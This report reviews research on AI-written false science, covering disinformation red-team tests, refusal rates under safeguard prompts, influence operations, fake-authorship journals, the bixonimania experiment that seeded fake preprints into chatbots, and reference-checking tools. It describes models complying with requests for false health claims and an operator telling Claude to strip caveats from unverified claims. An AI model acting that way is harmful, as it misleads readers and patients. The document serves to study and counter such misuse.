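Writing a false result that a specialist would not catch is harder. *FLAWS* used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 to alter papers from a leading machine-learning conference so that a central claim no longer held, and discarded trivial changes, leaving 713 altered versions. Models can evidently identify what a claim depends on and undermine it while keeping the paper coherent. But human researchers had written nearly all of the text, and the benchmark tested AI models, not people, on finding the errors. *BadScientist* (2025) had an AI agent write entire papers without running any experiments, but its reviewers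 were also AI models.

The health studies did not test their texts on readers either. In the 2026 re-test, two authors who research health disinformation counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact with no correction or disclaimer, however well or badly it was written. Menz and colleagues call the output of 2023 "highly persuasive", but they based this on its features, not on readers' reactions. In *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* (2024), the Royal Society describes an event that did involve people with subject knowledge, 40 postgraduates in health and climate science. They were asked to look for weaknesses in the models, so they knew that the text they were reading came from a model and might be false.

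Specialists have struggled to recognise AI-written science. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a group led by Catherine Gao at Northwestern University had it write 50 medical abstracts to see whether scientists could spot them, Scientific American reported. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) write in *Confidence without consensus?* that reviewers did so with reasonable but imperfect accuracy, mostly by noticing vague and formulaic phrasing. In a newer test of their own, they had three models each write new abstracts for 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists read these 45 abstracts along with the 15 originals, and correctly identified 49% of the AI-written abstracts and 62% of the human ones. They identified 40% of the abstracts written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Confident reviewers were no more accurate than hesitant ones, and the urologists agreed with each other about as often as chance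 would predict.

That striking failure was in identifying who wrote the abstracts. The models had the text of a real study and instructions not to make anything up, so a urologist who mistook an AI abstract for a colleague's work could still be right about the medicine. The credibility ratings are more relevant here. They did not differ between human and AI abstracts, which suggests that the prose of a false abstract would not reveal that it was false. An expert might still notice that a drug worked implausibly well, but this study did not test that. Only one of the eight panel members was a fully qualified attending physician, so the study also provides little evidence about senior reviewers.

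The evidence is better on whether lay readers can tell true from false. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Participants generally rated the true texts as more credible. They found the false ones more believable as a chatbot conversation than as an article, but the forum format had a similar effect, so the conversational form may matter more than the AI label. The experiment varied only the format, so it can't show whether a model writes more persuasive falsehoods than a person does.

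A fair test of deception would also need a human forger for comparison, because people were good at faking science before language models existed. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe a trade in which brokers place the products of paper mills in particular journals, and predatory journals publish without quality control. Such a business already has plenty of plausible text, but AI reduces the work involved. The University of Kent's *AI makes fraud scaleable* describes a scientific fraudster who got careless and used the same data in more than one paper. It argues that someone with a generative model could produce new data for every paper. That is a plausible argument about the volume of fraud, but it gives no reason to think that any single forgery would be better than a skilled human's.

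The headlines about these studies go further than the evidence, which shows that many models will quickly write large amounts of false science that looks right at a glance. None of the experiments measured whether an expert who read the methods and checked the numbers would believe it. Convincing an expert may not be very hard, though. *FLAWS* cites controlled studies in which human reviewers missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance.

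### How much do refusals help?

Menz and colleagues took Claude 2's refusals as proof that effective safeguards are feasible. One company had released a capable model that would not write the posts, so its larger competitors could do the same. The 2025 study made a similar argument from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused more than half the time, Cyprus Mail reported. ChatGPT's improvement since then strengthens the case, because a second developer has now matched the first on the same requests.

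Safeguards can also take little effort to add. Meguimtsop and Acuna gave their eight models a standing instruction to consider first whether a request would assist misconduct, and refusals of improper requests rose from 58% to 87%. With a list of ten principles of responsible research instead, the rate was 86%. The effect of the first instruction varied between models. On the best-disguised requests, DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate rose from 9% to 86%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 6% to 31%.

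Refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from 2% to 6% with the first instruction and to 4% with the second. As with checking tools, the effect depends on the base rate. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were improper, the first instruction would stop 29 more of them and turn away nearly 400 more honest users. Fewer honest users would probably be turned away in practice, because the honest requests in this benchmark, unlike most everyday questions, were designed to resemble misconduct.

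Sceptics argue that a deceiver needs only one willing model. In November 2025, four of the six chatbots in the Adelaide group's test wrote false health claims, while the other two wrote none. Open-weight models make the problem harder because anyone can download and run them. A developer can add a standing instruction to its own service, but whoever runs a downloaded copy decides what instructions it gets. TIME noted in 2023 that people could use Llama 2 without Meta's oversight. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 wrote the misleading text in 49 of the 50 cases, after repeated requests where necessary, though a few of the statements, such as one about coffee and the heart, were more debatable than false.

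Both views can be right, because they concern different people. A paper mill or an organised campaign will try several models and use one that complies, so refusals by the others delay it by only an afternoon. A doctoral student with a deadline and no results may have only one chatbot open, so a refusal could matter, particularly since most refusals in SciIntBench came with a correction or an honest alternative. None of these studies followed users after a refusal to see whether they took the advice or opened another chatbot.

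## Has AI been used to pass off false science, and did it work?

Once a model has written a false scientific text, someone still has to publish it and get people to believe it. People have tried, but the known cases are mostly crude, and in many of them the aim was to collect fees or citations rather than to influence public opinion. Skilful forgeries are harder to notice, so the known cases may not be typical.

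### A climate paper with a chatbot as first author

In March 2025 a little-known journal published a paper arguing that humans are not responsible for climate change. Its first author was Grok 3, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. One of the human co-authors was Willie Soon, an astrophysicist who has received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry, according to *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, a report by the news agency AFP in the Bangkok Post.

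*What is peer-review?*, an article by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, notes that the journal, Science of Climate Change, is published by a group opposed to mainstream climate science and that the journal's stated aim is to publish work contradicting the UN's climate panel. The journal accepted the paper 12 days after submission. The authors thanked its editor-in-chief, Hermann Harde, among others, for careful edits, and Grok's analysis drew on contested papers by Harde and Soon.

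The authors wrote that Grok had produced the entire manuscript under their guidance. They released their datasets but not their prompts, as the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik pointed out, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok analysed the evidence or wrote up a conclusion it had been given. The argument was old. Gavin Schmidt, NASA's top climate scientist, called the paper a "retread", and the historian Naomi Oreskes told AFP that the use of AI was a ploy to make a false argument seem new. AI mainly added an appearance of neutrality. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher at the University of Maryland, objected that anyone could say a machine wrote their paper and call it unbiased, without offering evidence.

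Robert Malone, whom AFP describes as a Covid-19 contrarian, promoted the paper in a blog post that has had more than a million views. The website Slay News told its readers that the paper had confirmed climate change to be "a hoax". Nobody has measured whether any of these readers changed their minds, and people who follow a contrarian blog may have already agreed with it.

The paper may not count as disinformation, because Soon and another co-author, David Legates, have long disputed the scientific consensus and may well believe what they published. They also advertised the use of AI, while most of the people in the cases below hid it.

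### Influence operations

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that promoted a scholarly-looking "International Burke Institute" (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The institute's website gave an address in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of the three had heard of the institute, according to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

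OpenAI checked 36 research articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author. An article on migration policy carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. Other articles seem to have been machine-translated from a Slavic language. In one, Germany's "traffic-light" coalition appeared as the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

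The copied articles lent respectability to the site's own product, a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and disparaged Western countries. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising the site, and told it to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. OpenAI found that ChatGPT wrote neither the articles nor the country reports based on the index. The summary above Brandt's article credits ChatGPT with building the institute, including its papers, which goes further than OpenAI's evidence.

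Brandt also reports a case closer to forged science. Meta found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-sharing platforms. Brandt does not say how many papers there were, whether AI wrote them or whether anyone read them.

The campaign reached few people. Its posts typically had few views, although the Telegram channels linked to it generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute rejects the accusations. OpenAI says it cannot determine how the operators were connected to the handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

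Anthropic has seen less of this. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models, none of them centred on fabricated research. The closest was an Iranian state-aligned network that attributed false claims to three American think tanks, CSIS, Brookings and RAND, during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. This doesn't require a forged study, because a famous name is enough for readers who don't check. In another case, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and a person linked to Russian state media told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Those claims were news, but the same instruction would work on the summary of a drug trial.

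Anthropic reports that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. A French advertising agency filled about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, mostly without visible response. The operations with the widest reach distributed their material through state broadcasters. But the sample is biased, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, chose the most notable cases, and shut down several operations before they could build an audience.

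### Fake papers for fees and citations

Academic publishing provides many more cases, though it is often unclear whether the papers are false. heise online's *Questionable "research" from generative AI on Google Scholar* describes an early attempt to count them. Researchers searched Google Scholar for two phrases typical of chatbots, including "as of my last knowledge update", and found 227 documents. They excluded 88 whose authors had declared their use of AI or had a legitimate reason to include the phrase. Of the remaining 139, nearly one in seven appeared in a reputable journal and almost two thirds in other journals. Common subjects were computing, the environment and health. Glynn (2024), who runs a collection called Academ-AI, analysed 768 similar examples of suspected undeclared AI use.

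These papers show that authors, reviewers and editors all failed to read closely. The results could still be right, since a researcher with good data might have asked a chatbot to write the introduction. The searches miss anyone who deletes the telltale phrase, which a competent fraudster would do.

Other cases are plainly deceptive, because the named authors did not write the papers. In 2024 Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, learned of an article under his name in a journal he had never heard of. He made a case study of the journal in *False authorship* (Spinellis, 2025). It had published 220 papers, and some of its supposed authors had died before their papers came out, according to *Identity Theft in Academia* (Dominy, 2026). Spinellis concluded that most of the papers were probably AI-generated and that the journal had put unsuspecting scholars' names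 on them. He thought that customers had bought authorship of others, and that a minority were real research. The article under his own name had already been cited three times.

Newer journals use the same trick with more famous names. *“AI Slop” Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names* (Asaf, 2026), an investigation first published by Times Higher Education, describes the case of Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg. He learned from a Google Scholar alert that a new paper had appeared under his name in the American International Journal of Research and Innovation. He complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address. The company replied that the article was gone, but it was still online under someone else's name, and two days later it appeared under a third.

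Said found two more journals with the same editor-in-chief and board. One had published dozens of papers under the names of prominent researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. All three web addresses date from 2026, but the sites display archives that go back several years. The journals advertise publication fees of up to $200.

The main targets of the deception are researchers who might pay to publish in these journals. Reese Richardson, who tracks predatory publishers at Northwestern University, told Dominy that such journals take on the identities of established scientists to appear legitimate. A new journal with an empty archive looks suspicious, but a language model can fill it for almost nothing, and the papers serve their purpose even if nobody believes or reads them. Said worried that a doctoral student would see his name and think it was fine to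 submit there.

Using a famous person's name can also expose the fraud. In April 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol, who has more than a million followers on social media, found a paper under his name that he had not written in a digital health journal. Within hours of his warning, the paper, the journal and the publisher had disappeared from the web.

People may also fake papers to raise citation counts. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a set of preprints, apparently real papers reworded with language models, that repeatedly cited the same researchers. The preprint server SSRN removed all 15 it had hosted. Two researchers whose citation counts had risen denied any involvement, and one of them told The Scientist that he had reported the articles himself.

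In *The New Age of Academic Fraud*, Koyama (2026) describes a forged paper he handled as an editor at the journal Explorations in Economic History. The paper was about whether the growth of the textile industry had increased support for the radical left in the Ottoman elections of 1918. It had a sensible question and a recognisable statistical method, and Koyama was about to send it to reviewers when he wondered whether the Ottoman Empire had held elections in 1918, which it had not.

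Koyama gave the paper to Claude, which found that every statistical model controlled for the distance to Petrograd, now St Petersburg. The author had taken a published study of Russia's 1917 election, rewritten the text to describe an invented Ottoman election and kept the original numbers. Koyama thinks the rewording might have got past a simple plagiarism check. The forgery was incompetent but nearly reached peer review, and a more careful forger would have changed the variable names.

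### A disease that does not exist

The fullest account of false science spreading comes from an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg who wanted to show her students where language models get their information. She invented a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turned people's eyelids pink if they looked at screens too long and rubbed their eyes too much. In 2024 her team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. She also mentioned it in a few blog and social media posts.

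In an interview with Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she designed the preprints to look credible to a machine, or to a person who only glanced at them. Universities rank highly as sources, so she made one up, and a city for it. Anyone who read the papers would have found them absurd. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". The methods section stated that the entire paper was made up and that its 50 participants did not exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory, and the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, for money.

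Osmanovic Thunström expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out. She thought the word might eventually surface, if at all, because of the blog posts. But chatbots picked up both the blog posts and the preprints. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among those that repeated the claim.

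When she described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and mentioned that she spent a lot of time at a screen, they went through some other conditions, including hyperpigmentation, and eventually suggested bixonimania. A real patient would have had to persist to get that far.

The word could have reached the chatbots in two ways. Developers train models on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that a non-profit has been gathering since 2007, so a model could have learned the word in training. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and could have found it there. A company can remove a page from its search results in a day but can't easily remove something a model learned in training, so the route affects how hard the problem is to fix. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both routes, but the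 experiment was not designed to distinguish them.

People also repeated the claim. A paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Neither the authors nor the reviewers can have read the preprint carefully. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made chatbots treat the disease as more real, because they could now find it in a peer-reviewed source. Cureus retracted the paper in March 2026, after the journal Nature asked about it. The preprints are no longer online.

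Crude fakes can therefore work, at least on chatbots and on authors who cite papers without reading them. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether better-written preprints would have spread further. The made-up word probably helped a great deal, because no other source used it and so nothing contradicted the preprints. A fake study claiming that measles vaccines cause blindness would have to compete with a large real literature. There is no evidence that any patient came to believe in bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström had consulted doctors and patients beforehand to keep the risk of harm low.

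### Do readers believe it?

None of these cases shows how much a false text changes what people think. Experiments on persuasion measure this directly, though those on AI have mostly dealt with news and politics.

The study closest to false science is *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), by Danry and colleagues. In an online experiment, 1,192 people made 20 judgments each about information such as news headlines, with help from an AI system that was sometimes deceptive. Sometimes the system only labelled an item true or false, and sometimes it also gave reasons. As a made-up example, suppose a headline falsely states that tap water causes hair loss. The system might just label it true, or it might add that chlorine weakens the roots of the hair. Participants found false labels more persuasive when they came with reasons. Deceptive explanations were even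 more persuasive than honest ones, perhaps because a deceptive explanation can use whatever reason sounds best.

Two studies have compared AI with professional persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and were paid to prepare, which they did for eight hours on average. In text conversations, they moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. AI moved views by 4.6 points more, or about 13 in all. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

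None of these studies was designed to test scientific claims. Policy positions depend partly on values, so a good speaker can change someone's mind about a policy without saying anything false. Readers might resist false science more, because a claim about a drug is true or false and they can look it up. But most people can't check a medical study themselves, and they may accept an argument that sounds expert. The Polish experiment on urine therapy and blood pressure did use health claims, but it varied only their format.

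There is also the question of who would read the text outside an experiment. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure, which means that the participants have to see the message. In ordinary life they could close the page. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps for this reason. People have to receive a message before they can accept it. If a message persuades 10% of its readers and 200 people read it, it persuades 20. A duller message that persuades 1% of a million readers persuades 10,000. (These numbers are invented.)

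### Does sophistication matter?

Everyone agrees that language models make false text cheaper. The dispute is over whether text was ever what deceivers lacked.

One side argues that AI has made a difference. A convincing false study used to require someone who knew the field, could write in its style and had weeks to spare. Few campaigns had such a person, but a model now does much of the work. Anthropic makes a similar argument about propaganda, saying the Iranian operators used Claude to produce manuals, plans and databases that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Brandt adds that AI removes the language mistakes that used to give foreign campaigns away, although she thinks it has sped up these operations without completely transforming them. The experiment by Danry and colleagues also supports this side, because it found that giving reasons for a falsehood makes it more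 believable.

The opposing view is that text was already easy to produce, and that the hard part is gaining an audience and its trust. Even before AI, anyone could copy a real article, reuse a discredited argument or lie about what a famous institute had found. Oreskes takes roughly this view of the Grok paper. Comparing the cases shows why the argument is appealing.

| Case | Where the text came from | How it reached people | Known reach |
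|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 climate paper | Grok 3, using contested papers | A well-known blogger | Over a million views of one post |
| Burke Institute | Mostly copied from real scholars | Its own social media accounts | Few views for typical posts |
| French agency's fake news sites | Claude, partly by rewriting real news | Its own sites and accounts | Little visible engagement |
| Journal that used Spinellis's name | Mostly AI, he concluded | The journal's own site | Three citations of the article under his name |
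| Bixonimania | Two joke preprints and some blog posts | Chatbots | Several chatbots and a journal article |

Text quality explains little of why some falsehoods spread further than others. The French agency had almost no readers for its thousands of fluent articles, while the bixonimania preprints stated outright that they were made up. The two falsehoods that spread furthest did so through sources people already consulted, a blogger in one case and chatbots in the other.

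Bixonimania supports the sceptics in one respect, because the text was deliberately bad, but it also suggests that AI can ease the shortage they point to. A person who asks a chatbot about sore eyes already trusts it to some extent, so anyone who gets a falsehood into its answers benefits from that trust without having to build an audience. If this works for subjects that people often ask about, the sceptics will have underestimated AI, even though they were right about text.

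The answer probably depends on who has to be fooled. For the general public, the evidence so far suggests that audience matters more. But crude fakes fail when specialists read them. Said thought AI had written the paper after just looking at it and its citations, and Koyama uncovered the rest of the Ottoman forgery after noticing one wrong date. A company that wanted a drug regulator to accept an invented trial would need a far better forgery. A capable model could make a real difference there, though no such case has been documented.

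An experiment could test much of this. Researchers could write up one false scientific claim as a bare statement, a clumsy AI paper, the best paper a current model can produce and a forgery by a skilled human. Some people would see each version presented as if it came from a famous journal, and others as if it came from an unknown website. The readers should include science journalists and specialists as well as the public, and the researchers would have to tell them afterwards that the claim was false. If belief is limited mainly by the quality of the text, it should rise as the writing improves, whatever the source. The journal's name should matter more if belief depends mainly on trust in the source.

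An experiment can't measure how many readers AI-written papers attract, because the researchers have to supply the readers. They could instead compare the readership of blog posts. Malone and similar bloggers promoted contrarian papers by human authors before 2025. If their posts about AI-written papers draw no more readers than those older posts did, AI has added little to the spread. To test chatbots, researchers could connect a model to a private search index, plant false papers of varying quality in it and vary how much real literature the index holds on the subject. This would show whether bixonimania spread because nothing contradicted it, without putting false claims on the public web.

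Evidence of successful forgeries is the hardest to get. Almost every case here came to light through a blunder, such as a famous person's name or a variable called "Distance to Petrograd". To find out whether better forgeries exist, investigators would have to take a random sample of influential papers that nobody suspects and ask the authors for their raw data.

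## How well can tools check references and claims against the literature?

A program can look up whether each work cited in a paper exists, and it can compare the paper's claims about each work with the work itself. Programs already find most invented references, but many programs also flag a large share of real ones. Comparing claims with sources is harder, and a false claim can pass if its source is also false.

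### Looking up a reference

In real reference lists, authors abbreviate journal names, mistype years and cite preprints that journals later published under new titles. Programs that accept a whole paper also have to extract the reference list from a PDF, which introduces further errors.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that starts from a single reference. It splits the text into fields such as title, authors, year and identifier, using fixed rules for common formats and a language model when the rules fail.

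Next, the program searches for the closest real publication. It can search arXiv first if the reference seems to come from there, and then tries three large indexes: Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Checkers search several indexes because none is complete. *citecheck* (2026), which describes a different tool of the same name, notes that PubMed is the authority on biomedical papers, while Crossref's coverage is broad but centres on works with a DOI.

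CiteCheck accepts a candidate only if its title is close enough to the cited one. It counts the edits (characters added, removed or replaced) that would turn one title into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − number of edits ÷ length of the longer title)

For example, "Vitamin D and falls in older men" becomes "Vitamin D and falls in older women" with two edits. The longer title has 34 characters, so the similarity is 94, though these could easily be different studies. A close title is not enough to confirm a match. If no title in the indexes is close enough, a language model searches the web.

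Another model then scores how well the reference matches the best candidate, from 0 to 10. The program labels the reference exact at 7.25 or above. Below 1.25, it labels the reference a "major hallucination", meaning that no such work seems to exist. Scores in between get the label "minor hallucination", meaning a real work with some wrong details. A second model reviews suspicious cases, such as a reference whose arXiv number belongs to a real paper with a quite different title.

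Khajavi and colleagues tested CiteCheck on physics references. They started with 982 real references, left 356 unchanged, and had a language model corrupt the details of 300 and rewrite 326 as papers that do not exist. They used 190 of these to set the score thresholds and tested the program on the other 792. It labelled 88.9% correctly. Used alone, CiteCheck's main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 70% correctly without web search and 82% with it. CiteCheck's own accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when web search was removed.

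The team also reports each label's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and is high only if both are. CiteCheck scored 98 out of 100 on major hallucinations but 82 on minor ones. A search for a paper that does not exist usually finds nothing, but a differently written author name may be an error or just a journal's house style.

The 98 is probably too high, because the team told the model that wrote the false references to put at least one made-up name in each title, such as "HelioTrace Method". The invented references in published papers can look more like real ones. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the AtomGPT reference checker, a free web tool, on the 100 invented citations that GPTZero found in NeurIPS papers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the citations' titles had an average similarity of 62 to the closest real paper. The author lists averaged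 only 8, so authors are a much better clue than titles.

AtomGPT's checker labelled 66 of the 100 faulty references as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial matches. It passed the other 6, whose titles were all almost identical to those of real papers. It therefore caught 94% if a partial match counts as a warning and 66% if it doesn't. The test included no sound references, so it didn't measure how often the tool wrongly flags them. Neralla and colleagues point out that a tool that flagged every citation would have scored perfectly.

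### How many sound references do they flag?

CiteAudit, a reference checker built by Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), has been tested more fully. It uses five AI agents to extract the references, look for them among those already verified, search the web, search scholarly sources and make the final decision. The slower scholarly search runs only if the web search is inconclusive. The team tested CiteAudit and several other systems on hand-checked references from real manuscripts.

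In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran a smaller test of five free tools. They used 104 references from three documents, and 33 of the references had problems such as wrong authors or a DOI that led nowhere. The table includes two of the tools, RefChecker (Russinovich and colleagues) and HalluCiteChecker (Sakai and colleagues).

| Checker | Test material | Faulty references found | Sound references flagged |
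|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | Real manuscripts | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Real manuscripts | 366 of 467 (78%) | 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) |
| GPTZero | Real manuscripts | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) |
| AtomGPT | Invented NeurIPS citations | 94 of 100 (94%) | Not tested |
| RefChecker | Three documents | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | Three documents | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

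The detection rates are mostly good, but several tools flagged about half of the sound references. GPTZero's staff reviewed every citation its software had flagged before they published the NeurIPS list, which was probably necessary given false-alarm rates this high.

Shi and colleagues designed both CiteAudit and the test, so its lead over the other tools may be smaller on other tests. Their figures have also changed since an earlier version of the paper, which reported that CiteAudit found all 467 faulty references and flagged only 100 sound ones, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

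Tests that use only clean bibliographic records can miss how often a tool would wrongly flag honest authors' references. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the sound references from real manuscripts, but none of the 3,586 in a second test set, which came from official bibliographic records.

Tests of these tools disagree partly because they treat warnings differently. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes a run of RefChecker on 26 of the paper's own references. The program reported no errors but gave 19 warnings, all about harmless differences, such as a preprint that had since appeared at a conference. Counting those warnings as false alarms would change RefChecker's result from very good to very bad.

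Which checker performs best also depends on what counts as an invented reference. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) sorts faults into 14 types, such as a false DOI or a real paper with the wrong conference. When real works with wrong details were no longer counted as hallucinations, a different checker came first. The false-positive rate ranged from 4% to 70% across the systems tested. Most of the language models also flagged too many papers published after their training data ended, which is a serious drawback for journals because authors often cite recent work.

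In tests by Kim and colleagues, database searches helped GPT-5.1 find more faulty references but also led it to flag more sound ones. Working from memory, it found 84% of the faulty references and flagged 41% of the sound ones. With up to five database searches per reference, it found 97% of the faulty references but flagged 48% of the sound ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

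Results were much better when a program with fixed rules settled the clear cases and GPT-5.1 judged only the uncertain ones. Together they found 97% of the faulty references and flagged 4% of the sound ones. Kim and colleagues had developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper limit.

### Why rare fakes produce so many false alarms

Even a false-positive rate far below 4% causes trouble when almost all references are real. The Lancet audit by Topaz and colleagues covered 97.1 million references and counted 4,046 as invented. Suppose that a tool finds every one of these and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest:

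false alarms = 0.001 × (97,100,000 − 4,046) ≈ 97,000

precision = 4,046 ÷ (4,046 + 97,000) ≈ 4%

So 24 out of 25 warnings would concern real references. At five minutes per warning, checking them all would take one person about four years of full-time work. CiteAudit's false-positive rate of about 5% would produce 5 million false alarms, and fewer than one warning in a thousand would concern a fake reference.

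A second check can greatly raise precision. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and mistakenly cleared 5% of the invented references, about 970 false alarms and 3,840 invented references would remain, and 80% of the warnings would be right. A person would then have 4,800 references to look at instead of 101,000, and could remove most of the remaining errors.

Checking a reference twice helps only if the two checks make different mistakes. An old doctoral thesis that no index lists will look invented however many indexes a program searches. The second check should therefore search somewhere else, such as the open web or a library catalogue.

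The Lancet audit appears to have kept false alarms rare by checking references in stages. Its filters and database searches left only about 360 false alarms among 97.1 million references, or about one in 270,000. That estimate rests on a small sample, and Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at the health-evidence organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter reporting the audit gives too little detail about its methods. Each filter may also have wrongly cleared some fabricated references.

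The 4% figure depends on the audit's very low count of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for the same collection in 2025. At that rate, about 73% of the imaginary tool's warnings would be correct, even without a second check.

A journal can handle false alarms more easily than an auditor can. If each manuscript has 40 references, a tool with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise a false alarm on only about one manuscript in 25. At CiteAudit's rate, each manuscript would get about two false alarms. Checking one manuscript at a time doesn't raise the share of warnings that are correct, but an editor can deal with two warnings, and the author can usually settle them by sending a link or a copy of the work. An auditor looking at papers from 2023 would have to track down thousands of authors.

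Money and time are hardly obstacles to checking references. Russinovich and colleagues report that RefChecker cost about four cents per paper in one large scan. CiteCheck's searches took an average of nine seconds per reference, so a list of 40 would take about six minutes. Invented references took twice as long as correct ones because the program had to search more sources before stopping.

### Does the source support the claim?

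An author can cite a real paper for something it never showed. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* mentions an estimate that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate and that about half of these errors are serious. Of the citations to one paper on folic acid, 70% were inaccurate.

Because this fault is so common, even a mediocre tool could be useful. If 250 of 1,000 citations were inaccurate, a tool that found 80% of the inaccurate ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would give 200 correct warnings and 75 false ones, a precision of 73%. Based on the Lancet audit's numbers, a checker for invented references would need a false-positive rate below 0.002% to match that precision.

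A program that verifies claims usually identifies a claim and the work it cites, finds the relevant passage in that work, and decides whether the passage supports the claim. This approach comes from general fact-checking, where the dataset FEVER popularised it in 2018. SciFact, a dataset that David Wadden and colleagues published in 2020, brought it to scientific papers. SciFact includes the reasons for each verdict, so researchers can train a program to find the evidence as well as reach the verdict.

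*RefVerifier* (2026) describes how a current tool searches for the passage. After checking that the cited work exists, the tool looks for a full copy, first among files the user has supplied and then in a series of open collections. It stops at the first valid PDF and compares the title on the first page with the reference to catch a wrong download.

The verdict is difficult even when the right passage is at hand. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceJudge*, entered a contest in which programs had to check AI-written scientific paragraphs, one sentence at a time, against evidence that the organisers supplied. For each sentence, the program had to choose one of five labels:

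- The evidence supports the sentence.
- The sentence names something that the evidence does not, such as the wrong figure or dataset.
- The sentence stretches a finding beyond what the researchers tested.
- The evidence contradicts the sentence.
- The sentence adds a cause or mechanism that the evidence does not show.

About 90% of the sentences in the training data were supported, so there were few examples of errors. Cai and colleagues created more by changing one detail in a supported sentence, such as "Table 4" to "Table 5". They trained five models on this data and combined their votes with those of two versions of GPT-5.5 that had detailed instructions. A vote for one of the reasons a sentence could be unsupported counted double, and a vote for "supported" counted slightly less than one.

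On the team's own development data, which it had also used to tune the system, ScienceJudge labelled every sentence correctly in 89% of paragraphs. In the contest, it labelled every sentence correctly in 47% of paragraphs in the first phase and 81% in the second. Its average F1 score across the five labels was 0.57 in the first phase and 0.91 in the second. It took first place with a combined score of 0.689, but the gap between the phases suggests that its performance depends heavily on the material.

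The contest also left out the search for evidence, and errors in that step would add to errors in the verdict. If a tool finds the right passage 80% of the time and then judges it correctly 85% of the time, it does both for only 68% of claims. (These two rates are made up.)

### When a correlation becomes a cause

In an invented example, a study followed 5,000 adults for ten years and found that people who drank at least three cups of coffee a day were 20% less likely to develop depression than people who drank none. The researchers warned that early symptoms might have made some people give up coffee. A later paper cites the study and says, "Coffee prevents depression by reducing inflammation in the brain."

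An existence check finds nothing wrong, because the study is real and the reference is accurate. A program that compares vocabulary might also pass the sentence, since coffee and depression appear throughout the study. To catch the error, the program has to split the sentence into three claims:

1. Coffee drinkers had less depression. The study supports this.
2. Coffee caused the difference. The study leaves this open, because the researchers did not decide who drank coffee.
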